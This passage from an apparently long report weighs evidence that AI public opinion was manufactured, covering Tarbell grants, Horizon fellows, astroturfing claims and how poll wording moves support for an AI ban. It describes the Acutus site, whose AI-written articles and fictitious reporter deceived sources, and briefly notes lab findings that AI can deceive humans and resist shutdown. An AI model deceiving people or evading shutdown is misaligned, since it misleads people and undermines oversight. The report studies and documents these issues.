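The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism gives reporters grants to cover AI and places fellows in newsrooms. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an attack on Tarbell in the conservative newsletter The Dossier, cites Tarbell's own public figures to report that grants average more than $7,600 per article and can reach $20,000. Fellows have worked at NBC News, Bloomberg, The Guardian and other outlets for up to two years. Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

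Each funded story ends with a line naming Tarbell. The newsletter's article opens by complaining about that line, yet it claims that readers have "no way of knowing" a foundation paid for the story. Many readers will stop before the last line, and those who reach it still have to look up who funds Tarbell. This is weaker disclosure than a notice at the top, but it doesn't conceal the funding.

Tarbell responds to such criticism on its website, saying that donors have no involvement, that a panel of independent judges scores applications, and that its staff neither see nor shape stories before publication. The Dossier's criticism is strongest on selection, because Tarbell's staff make the final choice when the judges disagree. A funder may be able to influence coverage by choosing which stories reporters can afford to pursue, even if it edits none of them.

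This kind of selection could tilt coverage even if every story were true. A critic could test whether it did by comparing funded articles with unfunded ones by the same reporters, or successful applications with rejected ones. The Dossier makes neither comparison and cites no funded article that was false. It also calls Dustin Moskovitz a major shareholder in Anthropic without citing a record of his current stake. In 2023, he pledged to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy.

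#### Acutus

The Wire by Acutus, a website launched in late December 2025, claimed to offer "independent reporting". Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that the site almost certainly had no reporters. The investigation began when Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI advocacy group Encode, received loaded questions from a "Michael Chen" whom nobody could trace.

Johnston's evidence that AI produced the site is strong. An AI detector classed 69 percent of its 94 articles as entirely machine-written and another 28 percent as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's code supports the result, because it includes a button for generating a draft and fields for an "AI interviewer". A typical review took 44 seconds. The operators published 42 articles that the automated reviewer had marked "needs_revision".

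The deception misled a Harvard Business School professor, Joseph Fuller, who wrote that he was pleased to share his thoughts with what he took to be independent journalists. An article about the AI safety advocate John Sherman named the clients of his unrelated video firm and said they had been asked whether they would keep working with him. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a February email from "Chen" about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

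Johnston offers circumstantial but fairly good evidence that Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, ran the site. Only four posts on X linked to Acutus, and the firm's president, Patrick Hynes, wrote or reposted two of them. The site quoted Hynes without mentioning a connection, and its coverage repeatedly matched his clients' interests.

The link to OpenAI is much weaker. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, which Brockman helps fund. Acutus also repeated many of the network's arguments. But Targeted Victory has other clients, and only about 15 percent of Acutus's articles, roughly 14, were about AI. Johnston found no payment from Leading the Future for the site, and he introduces his conclusion with "If I'm right". PauseAI went further, telling its readers that the trail of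 ownership appeared to lead to OpenAI.

OpenAI and Leading the Future both distanced themselves from Acutus, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). The article acknowledges that they may be telling the truth, since clients who work through networks of political committees and agencies can be unaware of what contractors do. Acutus published nothing new after the investigation. The site is strong evidence of deceptive methods, but it had attracted almost no readers, so it is very weak evidence that those methods changed public opinion.

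### Advisers in Congress

Horizon, a nonprofit, exerts a different kind of influence by placing technology fellows in government. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the organisation and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. More than a dozen AI fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, including some on the staff of three senators leading work on AI legislation.

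Critics objected to the conflict of interest and the lack of publicity. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement suggested an attempt to hide the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, and called for full disclosure.

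Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme doesn't pursue particular policies, test applicants' beliefs about AI or choose the offices where fellows work. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in selecting or placing the fellows. Politico found a 2022 document that somewhat weakens this defence. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

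A spokesperson for Senator Richard Blumenthal said the senator makes his own decisions, and Senator Martin Heinrich's office said senior staff always supervise its fellow. Federal law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and organisations with no connection to effective altruism, such as TechCongress, also pay them. Horizon also filled a gap, because Congress employs few people who understand AI.

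The same investigation describes a more secretive approach at RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funds. Jeff Alstott, a researcher there, shared a proposal for AI licensing with about 40 congressional staff and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made the request because the document wasn't final. This may be a good reason to regulate how think tanks lobby, but it has little to do with manufacturing public opposition, since the public never saw the proposal.

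### Citizen groups

Humans First presents itself as a nonpartisan movement that gives ordinary people a say in AI's future. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls it fake. According to the newsletter, two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California and set up a companion lobbying organisation two months later. They recruited Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, as a co-founder. The group's website doesn't mention Zhang or Agarwal.

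The Dossier treats *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which Bannon signed, as the product of carefully engineered meetings that involved FLI. The declaration's website (2026) openly lists the safety groups FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI as supporters, alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Unions and family organisations also have their own reasons for worrying about AI, and The Dossier concedes that Bannon's scepticism may be genuine.

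The list of supporters doesn't show who founded Humans First. The Dossier relies on an incorporation record that it describes but doesn't quote, and it prints no reply from the group or from the Center for AI Safety. It also doesn't trace any money from the Center to Humans First. It reports that Coefficient Giving has granted the Center more than $12 million, but two people can start a group in their spare time without their employer funding it.

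If the Center did pay for Humans First and hide its role, the group would fit the definition of astroturfing, even if everyone at its town halls was sincere. If two employees merely founded it, the omission would still mislead visitors about the group's origins, but the group would have no hidden sponsor. The charge that Humans First is a vehicle for censorship has even less support, because the newsletter quotes no proposal from the group to restrict speech.

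According to Johnston, Build American AI boasts of nearly a million "grassroots" backers, whom it recruited through extensive paid advertising. They may be real people who agree with the message, but "grassroots" is misleading because a person who clicks on an advertisement and leaves a name hasn't organised anything. Johnston also mentions accusations that OpenAI secretly organised a coalition for children's safety to lend credibility to its own proposals.

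The Center for AI Safety is also building a network to spread its message, but openly. In June 2026 it advertised for a social media manager at a salary of $120,000 to $160,000. 虎嗅网 quotes the task as "build the amplifier network", which means finding creators and video editors who will keep sharing the organisation's material. Although the sponsor is public, people who see a clip many times may still mistake planned repetition for widespread agreement.

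### Model Republic's study of 10,000 posts

Johnston studied the attacks that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation to see whether critics on X were organised in this way. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to find the posts and the dozens of accounts promoting them, then charted how often each of nine lines of attack appeared per day. These included claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that METR, which tests AI models, is untrustworthy.

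The active accounts included Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and the *All-In* podcast. The commentators with no known industry ties included Mike Adams, known as the "Health Ranger", and Jim Stewartson, a left-wing critic who sees fears about AI as industry hype.

The sudden rise in all nine lines after the resignation doesn't establish coordination. Any very popular post will provoke replies, and people who dislike safety advocates didn't need instructions to criticise the resignation. Shared briefings, payments or unusual runs of identical wording would be better evidence. It would also help to run the same kind of search on accounts that *praised* the resignation, which might reveal an equally tight group of safety organisations, their staff and their grantees.

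The categories also mix insults, such as calling a movement a cult, with ordinary policy arguments. One of Johnston's nine lines is that existing liability law can take the place of new regulation, an argument that sensible people make. Counting it as part of a backlash makes the campaign look larger.

Most of the organisations Johnston names posted under their own identities. A venture capital firm that criticises regulation from its own account is open about its interest, however often it posts. The study therefore supports the claim that the industry and its allies pushed the message hard, but it doesn't show astroturfing. Dowdell's later findings about unlabelled posts would show astroturfing if he is right about the payments.

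Johnston has a stake in the argument. He runs The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes The Midas Project as an AI safety nonprofit. Johnston also believes the same industry network used an anonymous account and AI-generated posts to attack him personally. Those are reasons to check his inferences, particularly about who paid for what, but the code on Acutus's website is evidence regardless of his stake.

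His position may affect the overall comparison more than any single finding. Model Republic, which looks hard for covert campaigns by industry, has published code and data, while The Dossier, which looks for covert campaigns by safety advocates, has so far offered less to check. More deception might therefore have been proven on the industry's side partly because the better investigators were looking there. Hossenfelder's story is a reason not to assume that there is no deception to find on the safety side.

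### The five answers for each campaign

"Unclear" in the table means the public evidence doesn't settle the answer. "Labelled" refers to what an ordinary viewer or reader would see in the message itself.

| Campaign | Sponsor public? | Labelled? | Scripted by sponsor? | Accurate? | Posed as spontaneous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety side** | | | | | |
| Protect What's Human advertisements | Yes, FLI | Unclear | Yes | Mostly slogans | No |
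| Protect What's Human creators | Yes, FLI | Unclear | Common framework; approval unclear | Unclear | Yes, if unlabelled |
| ControlAI sponsorships | Yes | Yes for Rational Animations | Co-written in that case | Overstates expert agreement | No |
| FLI media grants | Yes | Unclear | No sign of it | Varies | Unclear |
| Frame Fellowship | Programme public | Unclear | No, but a 60% subject quota | Varies | Unclear |
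| Offer to Hossenfelder (her testimony) | No | Never made | Yes | Unclear | Would have, if unlabelled |
| Tarbell grants | Yes | Yes, at the end of articles | No sign of it | No false article cited | No |
| Horizon fellows | Yes, but little known | Not a public message | No sign of it | Not applicable | No |
| Humans First | Unclear who pays | Founders absent from website | Unclear | Unclear | Alleged, not proven |
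| **Industry side** | | | | | |
| Build American AI advertisements | Group yes, donors no | Unclear | Yes | Forecast nobody can check | No |
| Build American AI's $5,000 videos | Group yes, donors no | Unclear | Yes | Forecast nobody can check | Yes, if unlabelled |
| Influencers on X | Named in one post | Mostly not | Supplied articles to promote | Unclear | Yes, if paid |
| Build American AI's supporter list | Group yes, donors no | Unclear | Not applicable | "Grassroots" is misleading | Partly |
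| Acutus | No | No | Yes, through AI | No, invented its reporter | Yes |
| Posts in Johnston's study | Organisations mostly named | Often clear from the account | Not shown | Mixed insults and arguments | Not shown |
| **No known sponsor** | | | | | |
| Spartz's "murder" video | None known | Not applicable | No | Real detail, misleading title | No |

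## Sponsored polls checked against independent polls

Campaigners also rely on polls, which can mislead even when everyone knows who paid for them. When FLI announced its call to prohibit superintelligence, Hardin cited FLI's own new poll as evidence that the technology "sorely lacks" public buy-in. This was a sponsored poll, one commissioned by an organisation with a stake in the answer.

If advocates' polls create the majorities they report, pollsters with no evident stake should get different answers to similar questions. These pollsters get much the same answers on whether Americans worry about AI and want more regulation, but the result on whether Americans want a ban depends heavily on the choices the pollster offers.

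### Who answers

A probability sample gives almost everyone in a population a known chance of selection, for example because the pollster dials random phone numbers. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys about AI for the website Our World in Data and left out every opt-in poll. To explain this choice, Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3 percent agreed.

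The AI Policy Institute uses opt-in panels and has a stake in the results. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI". The institute's sister organisation campaigns for legislation.

The AI Policy Institute's latest large poll reached 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.2 points, which covers only chance variation, not how people who join survey panels differ from everyone else. The institute also points out that YouGov got similar results in 2023, when the institute paid it to repeat some of the institute's questions. That is fair evidence that the institute's panel isn't unusual. But YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers, and repeating a question word for word repeats any slant in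 the wording.

The institute's results on general worry about AI are, if anything, milder than independent ones. In June 2026, 56 percent of its respondents were more concerned than excited, 18 percent were more excited and 19 percent were neutral. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked a similar question later that month and found 52 percent more concerned, 9 percent more excited and 37 percent equally concerned and excited. Worried people outnumbered excited ones by about three to one in the institute's poll and by nearly six to one in Pew's.

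### A ban compared with what?

The AI Policy Institute has repeatedly asked people to choose between two approaches to regulation. One is a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, until research proves such systems would be safe. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording for June, *Generic Toplines* (2026) covers a January 2026 poll of ten closely fought House districts, and *AIPI Toplines* covers January 2025.

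| Poll | Ban against no regulation | Ban against safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 48% to 18% | 20% to 58% |
| January 2026, House districts | 62% to 20% | 22% to 64% |
| June 2026, national | 63% to 17% | 21% to 66% |

In June, support for nearly the same ban was 42 points lower, at 21 percent compared with 63 percent, when the alternative offered was a set of safety rules. Someone who quoted only one of these figures could claim either that Americans want to halt AI or that they reject a halt, depending on the figure chosen.

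Both pairings have a weakness. The "no regulation" option places all responsibility for illegal activity on users and requires nothing extra of developers, which makes it an unappealing alternative, so the 63 percent overstates enthusiasm for a ban. The safety rules, which the institute calls guardrails, require companies to prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons and from evading human control. Respondents who doubt that anyone knows how to do this can express their doubt only by choosing the ban or "not sure", so the 21 percent may understate how many people would object if the guardrails didn't work.

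The institute interprets its own numbers cautiously. It describes support for the ban as more a rejection of no regulation than a call for prohibition, which one would not expect from a group trying to manufacture a majority for a halt. It was more selective in its press release on the House-district poll and a February 2026 poll of Senate states. There it reported that 81 percent of voters in the House districts preferred guardrails to no regulation, but left out that only 22 percent preferred a ban to guardrails.

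Neither pairing measures opposition to superintelligence specifically, because the ban would also cover a slightly better chatbot. The June poll came closer: 82 percent agreed and 8 percent disagreed that companies should not build AI "smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control them". But the statement mentions no downsides, such as delayed medicines or a Chinese lead in AI, and survey researchers have long known that some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. A respondent could also consistently want guardrails for next year's models and a halt before AI becomes smarter than people.

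The institute's questions about local data centres show the same effect. In a choice between a ban and data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When the alternative came with AI guardrails and job protections, support for the ban fell to 38 percent.

### The missing middle

Leaving out a middle option pushes people towards the extremes. In January 2026 the institute asked whether states should be allowed to regulate AI, and 52 percent said yes and 33 percent said no. In June it added a third answer, that states could regulate until Congress passes a federal law. Half of respondents chose it, while 20 percent favored letting states set their own rules and 16 percent favored barring states from regulating AI. The two samples covered different places, but that probably explains only a little of such a large shift.

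The institute then added the 50 percent to the 20 percent and reported that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. An opponent of state laws could add the same 50 percent to the 16 percent and report that 66 percent would let federal law replace state rules, either now or later. Both sums are correct, so a reader needs to see all three answers.

Independent pollsters also differ in whether they offer a middle option. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and about a third say more good, far above the 9 percent in Pew's survey who are more excited than concerned. Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development (Balara,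 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But the question had no option for people who wanted both safety and a lead over China, and it described one side as "careful", a word few people dislike.

### Examples and arguments inside the question

A pollster can also influence an answer by supplying reasons for it. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the advocacy group Demand Progress asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years and gave biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. Sixty-three percent said yes. The examples make it easier to say yes, and because the question asks only whether AI "could" be used dangerously, even an AI enthusiast might agree.

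The AI Policy Institute says that its central questions present both the case for regulation and the counterargument. But in its best result, 78 percent chose guardrails and 8 percent chose no regulation, and the published wording of that question describes the two options without mentioning a drawback of either. The institute did include critics' arguments in its questions on several other proposals, where support ranged from 55 to 71 percent. Since the proposals differ, the missing criticism can't explain the whole gap. Even so, the lower figures, which are still majorities, better indicate how people respond when they hear an objection.

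One of the report's headings also overstates the results. It says every oversight measure tested got more than 65 percent support among Republicans, but government-led safety standards got 61 percent and international coordination got 49 percent.

Polls can differ even when their wording is the same. The institute asked about export controls in identical words, with arguments from both sides, and found 50 percent support in January 2026 and 64 percent in June. Opinion may have moved, or voters in ten contested districts may differ from voters nationally. Two polls aren't enough to separate these explanations.

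### FLI's superintelligence poll

The poll by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) matters most here because FLI proposed the buy-in test. The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for it from 29 September to 5 October 2025, contacting them by text message and through an online panel. FLI's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) states that the firm selected all respondents at random, but the methodology page doesn't explain how the panel recruited its members, so outsiders can't easily check whether the sample is good.

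Respondents read a description of "Superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, with examples ranging from scientific discoveries to outmanoeuvring human organisations in business or war. They also read that many researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. The description ended with one clause on enormous benefits and another on extreme risks.

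This explanation is reasonably balanced, and people needed one because many have never thought about the subject. But the sentence about months or weeks presents a disputed forecast without mentioning researchers who expect a slower transition. The poll also asked people to rate lists of benefits and risks, including extinction. If those lists came before the question about whether to build the technology, as the order of the report suggests, they could have influenced the answers in either direction.

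In the main result, 64 percent were "not bought in" to superhuman AI, 16 percent were "bought in" and 16 percent were "ambiguous". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which discloses that FLI donates to its publisher, splits the 64 percent into 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34 percent who wanted it developed only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

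Those 34 percent are conditional supporters, and FLI's statement requires a scientific consensus on safety before anyone builds. If scientists reached that consensus and respondents kept to their answers, the conditional and bought-in groups would together make up 50 percent, or 66 percent if all the ambiguous respondents joined them. The poll that FLI cited as proof that buy-in is missing therefore also suggests that buy-in might be within reach once the safety condition is met.

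#### The 95 percent claim

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, claimed more than the data support. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, quotes him as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone except the 5 percent who wanted development "as quickly as possible", so it includes people who were unsure, people in the ambiguous group and roughly 11 percent who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) similarly equates the 5 percent with support for the status quo, although development through normal business processes is also a fair description of the status quo.

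Answers to another question in the same poll contradict the slogan. Respondents could support or oppose each of several approaches to advanced AI, and 39 percent of those who scored lowest on a knowledge quiz supported unrestricted development. That group was 15 percent of the sample, so the supporters in it alone made up about 6 percent of all respondents. Among people who work in AI, 52 percent supported it.

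#### Two problems with the details

FLI reports that people who know more about AI want stricter rules. Seventy-two percent of those with high quiz scores were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49 percent of those with low scores. But the quiz gave credit for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Although both claims have support from laboratory tests, people who already fear AI are more likely to believe them, so the score partly measures worry. Respondents who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, however, tended to be more open to development.

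The ratings of risks look noisy. Sixty-six percent of respondents called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, while 23 percent called it a bad reason. It is hard to believe that nearly a quarter of Americans consider extinction a poor objection, so some respondents probably read "bad" as a description of extinction itself. If so, the poll understates concern about extinction, whereas a manipulative sponsor would want to overstate it.

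These faults make the exact percentages unreliable, but they don't amount to an invented majority. The slogan is worse than the poll.

### The dispute over Blue Rose

In March 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, attacked a survey by Blue Rose Research on AI and the cost of living. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls the survey a Democratic Party messaging document and notes that its last slide is about finding rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". Blue Rose was therefore trying to help a party win elections, so the survey is weak evidence about the safety movement, but it is a useful example of how many assumptions a question can contain.

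ITIF's best example is a choice between two policies. One would help American workers even if that limited technology companies' profits. The other would give those companies incentives "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". ITIF is right that this wording favours the workers' option, because it presents the first policy as hurting rich companies and the second as hurting ordinary people. A fairer version would mention what workers might lose if new technology arrived more slowly.

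ITIF also objects that Blue Rose presented an economy "already rigged for the elite" as an established backdrop and not as a hypothesis. But Blue Rose asked respondents whether they agreed with that statement, and 64 percent did, so it did test the claim, though in a format that invites agreement. Whether the statement also affected later answers depends on the question order, which ITIF doesn't give.

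The most serious charge concerns an advertisement that Blue Rose tested on respondents. The advertisement presented a projection, which it may have attributed to experts, that AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. ITIF says the figure has no credible basis. An experiment can accurately measure how persuasive a false claim is, but a party that used the result to choose its advertisements would be manufacturing opinion by deception.

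ITIF is less convincing when it accuses Blue Rose of burying the most balanced finding. Blue Rose led with the 69 percent of respondents who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, rather than the near-even split between those optimistic (44 percent) and pessimistic (41 percent) about AI's future. ITIF says this split reflects "actual public sentiment," but none of the five surveys in Roser's comparison shows anything like an even split, so ITIF has chosen the more unusual number. ITIF also dismisses superintelligence as science fiction, but opinion about superintelligence is what matters for a buy-in test.

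ITIF has a position of its own. It describes Blue Rose's approach as anti-business populism and argues that productivity-enhancing technology broadly raises living standards. It wanted the poll to focus on the "frankly poor job" that governments do in helping displaced workers, but that question would also assume its answer. ITIF may still be right about the wording, which readers can judge for themselves. It also concedes that the public's underlying anxieties are not manufactured, and this is more credible because ITIF is so hostile to the poll.

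### Checking the industry's polls

Industry polls deserve the same scrutiny, but the public sees less of them. Leading the Future pays its pollsters through two new companies, which hides who they are, and companies and advocates alike can keep results they dislike private. The faults in advocates' published polls therefore don't show whether the industry's polls are better or worse.

An AI company could take a favourable headline even from FLI's poll. Eighty-three percent of respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 70 percent said the same of faster economic growth. A press release that quoted only those numbers would be accurate but as misleading as one that quoted only the risks. A reader can check either release the same way, by asking who answered the poll, what they read beforehand, which alternatives they had and which results the sponsor left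 out.

### Pollsters with no evident stake

Roser's comparison covers surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. Their questions and middle options differ, but each found more Americans negative about AI than positive. In the Ipsos survey, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent extremely good. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, only 9 percent gave the positive answer. Gallup says attitudes cooled in 2026 after improving for two years.

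The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 39 percent of respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, 18 percent expected a positive impact and 35 percent expected an equal mixture. Sixty-eight percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22 percent about the right amount and 8 percent too much.

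People can expect AI to do good and still want it regulated. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that in the center's earlier survey, 43 percent of those who expected AI's impact to be *very positive* thought the government had done too little. In the same survey, 57 percent expected AI to benefit medical research.

Polls from September 2026 found similar results. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*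 (2026), 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Although the question stated this drawback, support equalled the AI Policy Institute's highest result, the 86 percent who wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems.

Independent pollsters can write leading questions too. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, but "could potentially" covers even a tiny one. The magazine The Argument asked registered voters how likely extinction was, and 27 percent called it likely. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 6 percent of the same voters named AI as one of their top two issues.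 A campaigner can therefore make the public look very worried or almost indifferent by choosing which of these three numbers to quote.

Support for a complete stop is also much weaker than support for caution. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

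| Pollster | What people had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **With a stake** | | |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Whether to develop superhuman AI, after a description | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe, 16% bought in |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on stronger AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
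| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Demand Progress, 2025 | Could AI be dangerous, with weapons as examples? | 63% yes, 17% no |
| Blue Rose, as quoted by ITIF | Optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future | 44% optimistic, 41% pessimistic |
| **No evident stake** | | |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% both |
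| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Has government regulated AI too little or too much? | 68% too little, 8% too much |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Speed of development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if slower | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options on pace | 30% stop until evaluated, 47% slow down |
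| CBS News, September 2026 | Whether to slow or stop development | Slow, but not stop |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid to stay ahead of China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |

Several of these polls found that 63 or 64 percent of respondents held an opinion, but the opinions differed: that a ban is preferable to no regulation, that AI development is too fast, and that superhuman AI should wait or never be developed. A campaigner who put these figures side by side could make them look like one stable majority for prohibition.

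### What this means for a buy-in test

Three findings are consistent across sponsors, samples and wordings: more Americans are negative about AI than positive, most want more regulation than there is now, and few want the fastest possible development. Advocates' polls didn't create those results. But the polls can't rule out that advocates' campaigns created the opinions, because an accurate poll would find the same opinions whether or not they were manufactured.

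Support for a ban is less consistent, ranging from about a fifth to almost two-thirds, depending mainly on the alternative. If officials running a buy-in test asked people to choose between a ban and unregulated development, building would probably lose heavily. If the alternative to a ban were strict guardrails, and people answered as they did in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, building would win by three to one. Both campaigns would then have more to gain from influencing the ballot wording than from running more advertisements.

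The test would also need questions about superintelligence itself, since most of these polls' questions concern AI in general or any system stronger than today's. Annenberg interviewed most of its respondents twice, about four months apart, and their two answers about AI's overall impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 no relationship. Those answers were moderately stable for such a new subject, but opinions about superintelligence, which nobody has used, could be less settled.

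FLI's poll comes closest to the right subject, and its most useful result is that 34 percent of respondents would accept superhuman AI once it was confirmed safe. They would be part of a 64 percent majority against building it if officials held a vote before there was a scientific consensus on safety. They could give supporters a majority if the vote came after such a consensus, unless they distrusted the scientists who announced it.

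## Whether opposition followed the campaign money in time and place

Polls repeated over several years and in many countries give some clues about where an opinion came from, though even an accurate poll can't settle the question. If safety advocates' campaigns made the public hostile to AI, hostility should have grown after the campaigns spent their money, been strongest where they spent it, and focused on the dangers they described. Up to the summer of 2026, the timing and content of the hostility fit this explanation badly, and the geography fit it only in part. Extinction did become a popular subject in September 2026, but an AI company's own researcher prompted that.

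### Timing

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports five years of answers to the question of whether increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Events that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | |
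| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | FLI's pause letter; the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | ControlAI pays for a YouTube video that gets 1.6 million views; FLI calls for a ban on superintelligence |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | FLI starts advertising in February; Pew's survey follows in June |

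Nearly all of the increase in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, more than two years before FLI's Protect What's Human advertisements appeared. In late June 2026, after four months of advertising, concern was two points higher than in 2025, a difference that could easily be chance. Concern hardly changed after 2023, while Weiss-Blatt's count of the safety movement's money grew by hundreds of millions of dollars.

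The objector's best evidence is the 14-point jump in concern in 2023. Both of that year's famous warnings came from organisations that depended on a few big donors. But millions of people also first used a chatbot around then, and Pew's table gives only the year of each survey, so it can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT. Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, as you would expect if everyone had encountered the same thing at once, whether that was the product or the headlines about it.

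Search records offer limited evidence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through both warnings and the Bletchley Park summit, a meeting of governments on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. A headline can frighten people who never search for the topic, so these records don't rule out that the warnings had some influence. But they suggest that the public was more interested in the grieving families and their lawsuits than in the warnings experts had signed.

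Even if the 2023 warnings did change minds, spending is an unlikely explanation, because a signed statement costs very little to publish. It works because newspapers cover it and readers respect people such as Geoffrey Hinton. Readers can also weigh an expert's opinion, which they can't do with a slogan repeated a hundred times.

Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but it has changed within groups. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 to 47 percent. Among those under 30, it went from 42 percent in 2023 to 39, then 47, then 55. Between 2023 and 2025, Republicans became less concerned and Democrats more so, until the parties were level. This looks more like a reaction to a change of president than to advertising.

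The increase among young adults fits the campaign explanation better than any other figure in the series. By 2025 advocates had begun paying online creators, whose audiences are often young. But concern in this group rose eight points in the year to 2025 and eight more in the year to 2026, so the extra creators and television-style advertising of 2026 didn't speed it up. Young people also had a more direct reason to worry, since the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. Pew Research Center notes that job loss was already among Americans' main reasons for concern in 2021.

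### Place

Pew's national figures are a poor test of whether Protect What's Human raised concern, because the campaign started in five states that contain roughly 9 percent of Americans. If the advertisements had raised concern by ten points across all five, the national figure would have gone up by less than one point.

A proper test would compare the change in those five states after February 2026 with the change in similar states that saw no advertisements. A survey the size of Pew's in June, which interviewed 3,488 people, could detect only a large effect. About 310 of those people would live in the five states if the states were represented in proportion to their population. That gives a margin of error of five or six points for each estimate, and more for the difference between two estimates. Detecting a three-point effect would take thousands of interviews in each group of states,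 both before and after.

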